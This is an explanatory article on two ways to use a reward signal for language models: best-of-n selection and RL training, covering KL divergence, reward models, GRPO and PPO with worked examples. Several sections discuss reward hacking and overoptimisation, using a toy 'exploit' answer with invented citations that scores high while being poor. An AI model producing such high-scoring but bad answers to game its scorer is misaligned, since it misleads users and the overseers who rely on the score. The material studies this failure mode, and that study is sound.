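# Selecting Among Sampled Answers or Training the Model: Two Ways to Use a Reward Signal

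## A generator, a score and two ways to use it

A reward signal is a numerical score for a language model's answer. Developers can use it in two ways. They can have the model write several answers to each query and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. Or they can train the model with reinforcement learning (RL), so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods need a model to generate answers and a scorer to grade them.

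Suppose a company runs an assistant for technical questions and has built a scorer that agrees fairly well with its expert reviewers. It could generate sixteen answers to every question and show the customer the one that scores best. This leaves the model unchanged and can go live within days, but each question costs roughly sixteen times as much to answer for as long as the service runs. Alternatively, the company could pay for one large training run and keep generating only one answer per question. The methods also differ in which answers they can produce, how varied those answers remain, and what happens when the scorer is wrong.

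### The policy and the reference model

Reinforcement learning developed around agents that act in an environment, such as a program playing a video game. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes language models in these terms, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. The policy is then the model itself, which gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability.

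The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate for the next token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.1. The model draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Best-of-n depends on this variation, because choosing among identical answers would make no difference.

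The reference model is the policy before selection or RL training changes anything. Usually it has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers. To measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here P is the new distribution over answers, Q is the reference distribution, and the sum runs over all answers y. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and training shifts the split to 90:10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours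 answers that the reference model would almost never give. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL divergence also applies to best-of-n. Selecting among samples changes the distribution of answers that users receive, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### The scorer

Many tasks have no formula for quality, so developers learn one from human judgements. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or give a consistent mark out of ten. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labellers to read a Reddit post and pick the better of two summaries. The full dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. To build the scorer, called a reward model, the researchers took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number,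 and trained it to predict the labellers' choices.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A leads by one point and about 88% when A leads by two. During training, each comparison produces a penalty of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

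The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score would not change its predictions. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality. The zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This choice does not affect the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

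When correctness has a definite test, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a check that isn't learned from preferences, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for mathematics or an answer key for exam questions. It is harder to fool than a reward model, though a program can still pass every test and fail on an input that the tests left out. Selection also requires a scorer that works on new questions, which some verifiers don't. An answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved, so it can supply rewards during training but cannot pick the best answer to a customer's new question.

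### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that a system optimises. The gold reward is a better measure of what the developers want, for example the verdict of careful experts who have time to check each answer. Developers use a proxy because experts can't grade everything. In research, the gold reward is often itself a stand-in, such as a new panel of human raters or a second, stronger reward model.

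Stiennon and colleagues measured one gap between a reward model's scores and human preferences. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred the edits (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the reward model preferred them only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, because it was biased towards longer summaries. The policies trained on its scores did write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which human judges preferred them to human-written ones by about five percentage points. Some of that difference may reflect a real human preference for fuller summaries, and after the correction judges still preferred the policy's summaries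 about 65% of the time.

A bias like this is mild. Reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking, is more serious. It happens when an answer gets a high score because of an error in the scorer rather than because the answer is good. Overoptimisation happens when optimising the proxy reward goes so far that the gold reward falls.

### What each method leaves unchanged

Best-of-n runs entirely at query time. The system draws n answers from the model, the scorer grades each one, and the user gets the answer with the top score. The model's weights don't change, so the team can raise n for hard questions, replace the scorer or switch the procedure off. Each query requires generating and grading n answers. Other names for the method include reranking, top@N and rejection sampling. The last name causes confusion because Lambert and others reserve it for a procedure that then trains the model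 on the selected answers.

RL training changes the model before it is used. The model answers a large set of training prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates new answers, and the process repeats. After training, the scorer is no longer needed, and the model again generates only one answer per query. The extra computation happens during training, which took about 320 GPU-days for Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. Training also changes how the model responds to other kinds of prompts. Their model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Unwanted changes can also extend beyond the training prompts in this way.

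"One answer per query" fixes the number of answers but not their length. A trained model that reasons for twice as many tokens needs about twice as much compute to run, so a fair comparison has to count tokens.

### A four-answer example

In a toy case, one prompt has only four possible answers. Each answer has a fixed probability under the reference model, a proxy score from the reward model, and a true quality that serves as the gold reward.

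| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 2 |
| D (the exploit) | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

The reward model's scores for answers A, B and C are exactly right. Answer D is the exploit, with the highest score and the lowest quality. It could be, for example, a confident, well-formatted reply with invented citations.

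The error is in the rarest answer because a reward model's training data is least likely to have corrected its mistakes on unusual answers. The model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between answers that existing models commonly produce. A single draw from the reference model has a mean true quality of 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.47. Any method that uses the score has to beat that figure to be worth using.

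### Origins, 2017 to 2022

Lambert dates the modern approach to 2017, when researchers trained game-playing agents on human comparisons of short stretches of play, and says it reached language models in 2019. Selection and RL training then developed side by side, often in the same paper and with the same reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used RL for their main summarisers and best-of-n as a quick way to compare scorers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried both methods on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, and their best system used selection without RL.

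*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison for GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation. On 115 factual questions, the supervised model's first answer passed 50.4% of the time. RL training raised this to 60.9%, while picking the best of 64 answers from the supervised model instead raised it to 80.0%. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the figures were 36.4%, 46.3% and 57.9%. With so few questions, the margins of error are around plus or minus seven points, so the gain from RL is less certain than the gain from selection. Selection also used 64 answers per question, while the RL model gave only one.

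### Where each method is used in 2026

RL training has since become a standard stage in building large models. To build a family of open-weight models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. It then trains a single model to reproduce the output of more than ten of these specialists. Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3 among other 2026 models with a similar recipe.

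Pairwise reward models remain the textbook case, but teams now have more scorers to choose from than researchers had in 2020. For tasks that are easy to check, the DeepSeek developers use rule-based verifiers or test cases. For the rest, they have replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer using a written rubric before grading it. The same network serves as both policy and grader, and RL trains it in both roles.

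Training can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs for each answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL with a reward for solving the task and a penalty for every token beyond a set budget. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the model first learned to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. Later in training, the extra tokens it used at higher effort settings began to raise its scores.

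There is less public evidence about selection than about training, since model reports describe training at length and give less detail on what happens between a query and its answer. Lambert writes that techniques related to best-of-n are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers pay for extra compute on each query. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, reports a result for a more loosely related method, the Ultra mode of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Ultra mode sets several agents to work on one task, though they may divide the work instead of competing to give the best answer. It raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%, which removes a little over a quarter of the remaining failures at a higher price for every task.

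## How to select among sampled answers

For a prompt x and n independent draws, best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score r:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y)$$

Selecting among n sampled answers takes a few lines of code. Choosing the generator, its sampling settings and the scorer is harder. If any of these is a poor choice, the method can use n times the compute of a single draw and return an answer that is no better.

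### Choosing the generator

Selection can only return an answer that the generator has produced, so the generator needs good coverage, meaning that it already gives good answers a reasonable share of its probability. If one draw is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent draws is correct, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, sixteen draws have an 81% chance of including a correct answer. With p = 0.001, the chance is 1.6%, and reaching 50% takes about 700 draws.

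Larger models usually have better coverage, but each answer takes more compute. When Nakano and colleagues compared model sizes and sample counts at equal inference compute, the efficient combinations included 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. With more compute, the efficient combinations used both a larger model and a larger n. They also found that carefully tuning the supervised model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the RL-trained model. Researchers should therefore tune the supervised model before comparing the two methods.

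Testing on questions with known answers shows whether the generator or the scorer is at fault. If pass@n barely rises as n grows, the generator lacks coverage or keeps repeating itself. If pass@n rises but the accuracy of the returned answers does not, the scorer is failing to select the correct answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes having a correct candidate from selecting it.

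### Setting the temperature

Temperature, written T, controls how much the sampled answers vary. The sampler raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so all n answers are identical.

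*CarBoN* (2025) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 with a small Llama model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At very low temperatures, extra samples added little, and at 1.6 accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers chose 0.8, which Nakano and colleagues had also reached by tuning against human judgements. But the best temperature depends on the model. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that models whose training data is closer to the task tend to do best at higher temperatures.

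The best temperature also depends on n. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. Almost every question had a single best temperature. It was zero for questions the model answered correctly at T = 0 and above zero for the others. This suggests mixing temperatures within a batch. The best possible mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of n, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature for each n.

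Their explanation is that only some questions are sensitive to temperature. At any sensible temperature, the model will almost certainly solve the easy ones within n draws and fail the very hard ones. At n = 16, temperature matters most for questions that a single draw gets right about 1% to 18% of the time. A team can therefore tune the temperature at the n it plans to use, even if its test questions don't closely match the difficulty of real queries. These results assume a perfect check of correctness. With a reward model, the best temperature may be lower, because higher temperatures produce more of the unusual answers that reward models misjudge.

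### Drawing and scoring the answers

Other sampling settings limit which tokens the model can draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p. Both remove some incoherent answers, but an answer that needs an excluded token can never appear, however large n is. The draws also need separate random seeds. Many identical answers in a batch are a sign of a repeated seed or too low a temperature.

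*REWIND* (2026) specifies its procedure in unusual detail. The system samples ten answers at T = 1.0 with top-k at 50 and a top-p that depends on the model. It scores each answer by the average log-probability the generator gives to the answer's tokens, computed before temperature or truncation changes those probabilities. Without averaging, the score would favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. The procedure excludes empty answers from the ranking and breaks ties in favour of the earlier candidate.

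A score of this kind needs no extra model, but it measures how predictable the wording is, and a common mistake can be very predictable. A verifier or a reward model is usually better. For people who train on selected answers, Lambert suggests picking one answer at random from each batch as a control and comparing the results. This works equally well for answers sent to users. If the top-scoring answers are no better than the random ones, the scorer isn't helping on those prompts. It also helps to compare the average length of the top-scoring answers with that of the whole batch, since a large difference may reveal a length bias like the one Stiennon and colleagues measured.

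The basic method then returns the highest-scoring answer. Variants can stop sampling once an answer scores high enough, or favour high scores without always picking the highest, to limit the damage from scoring errors. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant of the second kind.

### The distribution that results

The probability of each answer after selection has an exact formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* by placing all possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score. Each answer occupies a segment as long as its reference probability. Drawing an answer from the model is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random, and best-of-n returns the answer whose segment contains the rightmost of n such points.

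The chance that all n points fall to the left of a position t is tⁿ. For an answer y, let F(y) be the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that scores strictly lower. These are the right and left ends of y's stretch, so the probability that the rightmost point lands between them is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score. If some do, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group. With a verifier that outputs only pass or fail, the passing group has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The success rate of best-of-n with a perfect verifier therefore equals pass@n.

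In the four-answer example, the proxy scores rise from A to D, so the values of F are 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 and 1. At n = 4, the exploit D has probability 1⁴ − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04.

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.130 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.527 | 0.185 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.304 | 0.666 | 0.524 |
| D (the exploit) | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.149 | 0.474 |
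| Mean proxy score | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.96 | 2.47 |
| Mean true quality | 0.47 | 1.10 | 1.37 | 0.58 |

Selecting from 16 draws nearly triples the mean true quality. At 64 draws, the exploit appears in almost half of all batches and is selected whenever it appears, which cancels most of the gain. The mean proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a team that watched only that score would miss the drop in quality.

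F and F⁻ depend only on the order of the scores, so giving D a score of 3,000 instead of 3 would leave every probability in the table unchanged. Bad scaling in the reward model therefore doesn't affect selection, but a lead of 0.01 points, which may be pure noise, counts as much as a lead of ten.

### How far selection moves the distribution

For the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the reference, Stiennon and colleagues and many later researchers used a simple expression:

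$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This expression gives a divergence of 1.84 nats for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The compute needed for selection grows in proportion to n, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Nakano and colleagues stopped RL training of their largest model at about 12 nats. By this expression, best-of-n would need more than 400,000 answers per query to reach the same divergence. If the generator samples at T = 0.8, the divergence is measured from the model's distribution at that temperature.

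Although researchers had treated the expression as exact, Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. With n = 4, the bad answer comes back only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. The true divergence is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\ln\frac{15/16}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{16}\ln\frac{1/16}{1/2} \approx 0.46 \text{ nats}$$

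while the expression gives 0.64. As n grows, the model approaches certainty on the good answer, and the true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The expression keeps growing without limit.

The proof returns to the points on the line. The rightmost of n uniform points has density nvⁿ⁻¹ at position v, and its divergence from a single uniform point is

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

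The expression is therefore exact for positions on the line. But users receive answers, and every position within an answer's stretch gives the same answer. Merging these positions can only reduce the difference between the two distributions, so the divergence between answers is at most the divergence between positions.

| n | Formula (nats) | Four-answer example, exact | Two equal answers, exact |
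|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.60 | 0.69 |

The size of the gap depends on how likely the model is to draw the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a reference probability above δ. A long essay has so many possible wordings that δ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact. The formula can be far off for short factual questions. It was already loose at around n = 20 when a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?"

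They propose a better estimate that needs only the reference probability ε of the answer that selection returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

For two equal answers and n = 4, this gives 0.50, much closer to the true 0.46. The estimate is conjectured, but not proved, to be at least the true divergence on average. Later theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the older expression as a bound. Older charts of reward against KL divergence may place best-of-n too far to the right, making selection look less efficient than it was.

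### How often the selected answer wins

A related figure is the win rate, the chance that a selected answer scores higher than a single fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half. Take the n candidates together with the fresh answer. All n + 1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. The fresh answer wins one time in n + 1, which leaves the selected answer with

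$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This win rate is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and repeated answers again make the actual rate lower. With two equally likely answers, the win rate can never exceed 75%, because half the time the fresh answer is also the good one and the two tie.

Here the same scorer picks the answer and decides which answer wins, so a high win rate doesn't show whether the scorer is right. In the four-answer example, best-of-64 wins 97% of the time by proxy score, even though nearly half of its answers are the exploit. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers from Nakano and colleagues' largest supervised model to that model's single answers 68% of the time, far below 98.5%, the highest win rate possible when the reward model scores the comparison.

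### Estimating every smaller n from one batch

To choose n, the number of answers to sample per question, a team needs to know how quality changes as n grows. Nakano and colleagues estimate this by drawing one batch of N answers per question and averaging the result over every possible subset of size n. Running a separate experiment for each value of n would waste most of the answers.

Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the batch by score, from the lowest answer S₁ to the highest S_N. The answer in position i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. If g is any measure of quality, the estimate for best-of-n is

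$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g(S_i)$$

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top answer ranks highest in three of them, the second answer in two, the third in one and the lowest in none, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it becomes noisier as n approaches N because the subsets overlap more, and at n = N there is only one subset. A reliable estimate for n = 64 therefore needs well over 64 answers per question, or many questions.

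The same calculation works for pass@k. If c of the N answers are correct, the weights add up to

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With 3 correct answers out of 20, the estimate for pass@5 is 60%. Putting the observed rate of 15% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ instead gives 56%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

The quality measure g should not be the score used to rank the answers, because the selected answers' average on that score can only rise with n. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. Its estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected this second model to overestimate quality at much larger n, because selection would eventually find answers that both reward models score too highly.

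### Selecting blocks or steps

Best-of-n chooses only among complete answers, which is inefficient when an answer has many parts that can go wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. Only one in 1,024 complete solutions is right on average, so even a perfect scorer finds a correct one among four attempts only 0.4% of the time. If the system instead drafts each step four times and keeps a correct draft whenever there is one, each step succeeds with probability 15/16, and all ten succeed 52% of the time. Both methods generate forty steps. Best-of-n would need about 760 complete solutions to match that success rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* contains a general version of this argument: when the reward adds up over many independent parts, the rewards of long answers cluster around the average, and the number of samples needed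 for a given gain grows exponentially with length.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for selecting among partial answers during generation. The model generates K candidate blocks of M tokens each, a scorer selects the best, and the model continues from there until the answer ends. A block can also be one step of a reasoning chain. The scorer is the difficult part because it has to score unfinished answers. It should estimate the value function, which is the average final reward if the reference model completes the answer from that point. An ordinary reward model is trained on complete answers and may estimate this badly, so Mudgal and colleagues trained a separate prefix scorer.

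When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 whole answers. On helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries, block-wise selection improved on the base model but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. One reason is probably that the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Larger blocks generally did better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

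*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable comparison, in which selecting among four candidates for each 16-token block achieved a higher worst-case reward (the lowest across several objectives) than selecting the best of 16 whole answers. The comparison considered the number of candidates but not the drift from the reference model, which can be much larger with blocks. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL bound for block-wise selection is the ordinary best-of-n bound multiplied by the average number of blocks. For a 256-token answer in 16-token blocks, with four candidates each, the bound is 16 × 0.64, or about 10 nats. Best-of-n would reach the same bound only at about n = 72,000. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of candidates therefore compares a heavily optimised policy with a lightly optimised one.

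Selecting block by block has an advantage in interactive products because a user can start reading once the system has chosen the first block, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until every candidate is finished. But early choices are final. If the scorer drops an opening that looks unpromising but would have led to the best answer, the system cannot return to it.

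## How to train the generator on the score

RL training can learn from every answer in a batch, while best-of-n keeps one and discards the rest. The training aims to make the model's single answer as good as one best-of-n would have picked.

### States, actions and episodes

Training algorithms often treat each token, rather than the whole answer, as an action. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, because a half-written answer is hard to score. Classical RL often discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that virtually all RL training on human feedback omits this discount, since it would give early tokens less credit for no good reason.

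For an agent, an episode can be a whole run with many tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. The trained model scored well above its untrained version on seven benchmarks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the reward comes from a checker, such as a theorem prover, that grades the finished attempt. In both cases, training has to use a single number to adjust the probabilities of what may be thousands of tokens.

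### From scores to a gradient

Once the scorer has graded a batch of sampled answers, training needs to know how to change the weights, written θ, to raise the average reward. It can't differentiate the scorer, because a test suite returns a pass or a fail and has no slope to follow. The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating only the model's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

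The second step uses the identity ∇π = π∇ln π to turn a sum over every possible answer into an average that a batch of sampled answers can estimate. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient splits into one term per token. Text returned by a search engine adds nothing to the gradient, because its probability doesn't depend on the model's weights.

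Used directly, this estimate is very noisy. If a reward model happens to give every answer a score between 5 and 6, each sampled answer gets a push upwards, and the bad ones lose probability only because the good ones get a stronger push. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward fixes this. The difference r − b is the advantage, which is positive for answers that beat the baseline and negative for the rest. As long as b doesn't depend on the answer itself, the expected gradient stays the same, because

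$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline also cancels the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores.

Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early work on human feedback, trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to predict the final reward at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, dropping PPO's second network, called the value network, roughly halves the memory and compute needed for training.

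### Eight answers, two of them correct

GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of answer i in a group as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and a verifier passes two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound first step in a solution that later goes wrong loses probability along with the mistake. Over many samples this should average out, since sound steps appear more often in correct solutions.

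If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight answers have cost as much to generate as before, but the reward gives no signal. The same happens when all eight are correct. For a problem the model solves with probability p, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability

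$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

When each answer's score is compared with its group's average, the model learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. For a group of eight answers, each correct with probability p, the chance of such a mix is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and only 8% at p = 0.01. Training therefore needs coverage, as selection does. Larger groups help, and with 64 answers the chance at p = 0.01 rises to 47%. Easier prompts and scorers that give partial credit also help.

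Dividing by σ changes how much weight each prompt gets. With one correct answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.65, while with four correct, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5, which are much closer together. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division because dividing by σ favours prompts the model gets almost entirely right or wrong. The drawback is a weaker training signal on hard problems with a single success, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

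Answer length creates another bias. The standard version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so it penalizes each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a fifth as much as each token of a wrong 200-token answer. This can teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Dividing by a fixed length instead of each answer's own length removes the difference.

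### Limiting the step

Suppose the policy gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 used the third token. For simplicity, assume that training directly adjusts the raw scores that the model converts into these probabilities. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises the third token's raw score by 0.1 × 1.73 × 0.9 and lowers each of the other two by 0.1 × 1.73 times its probability. The new probabilities are 0.483, 0.393 and 0.123.

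Generating answers is expensive, so developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated steps could push the model much too far on the evidence of a few samples. PPO limits this by tracking the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

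For each token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. In the three-token case, the ratio is 1.23. If ε = 0.2, this exceeds the limit of 1.2, so that token contributes no gradient to further steps on the batch. With a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. The limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage, the full gradient still acts to raise it.

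GRPO keeps this clipped objective and changes only the advantage and how it applies the KL penalty. With clipping, a token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, so each batch can only slightly raise the probability of a key reasoning step that the model seldom takes. Lambert describes two alternatives that developers of large models have adopted. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length, and CISPO caps the ratio's influence without cutting off any token's gradient.

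### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

Left to maximise reward alone, training would move all the probability to the top-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant β sets the price of drift in units of reward per nat. This objective has an exact optimum, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define the tilted distribution as

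$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Writing out both terms of J as sums and collecting them under one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The tilted distribution π* is therefore the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*. Liu (2026) notes in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the same identity holds for runs of many steps. If developers set a maximum divergence instead of fixing β, the optimum is again a tilted distribution, with β chosen so that the divergence reaches the maximum.

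In the four-answer example at β = 1, the weights are 0.60 × e⁰, 0.30 × e¹, 0.09 × e² and 0.01 × e³, or 0.600, 0.815, 0.665 and 0.201. They add up to Z = 2.28, so the exploit D has a share of 0.201 / 2.28, or 0.09. At β = 0.5 the exponents double and D's share rises to 0.34.

| | Reference | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.263 | 0.051 | <0.001 |
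| B | 0.300 | 0.357 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.418 | 0.666 |
| D (the exploit) | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.343 | 0.149 |
| Mean proxy score | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.05 | 1.96 |
| Mean true quality | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.38 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

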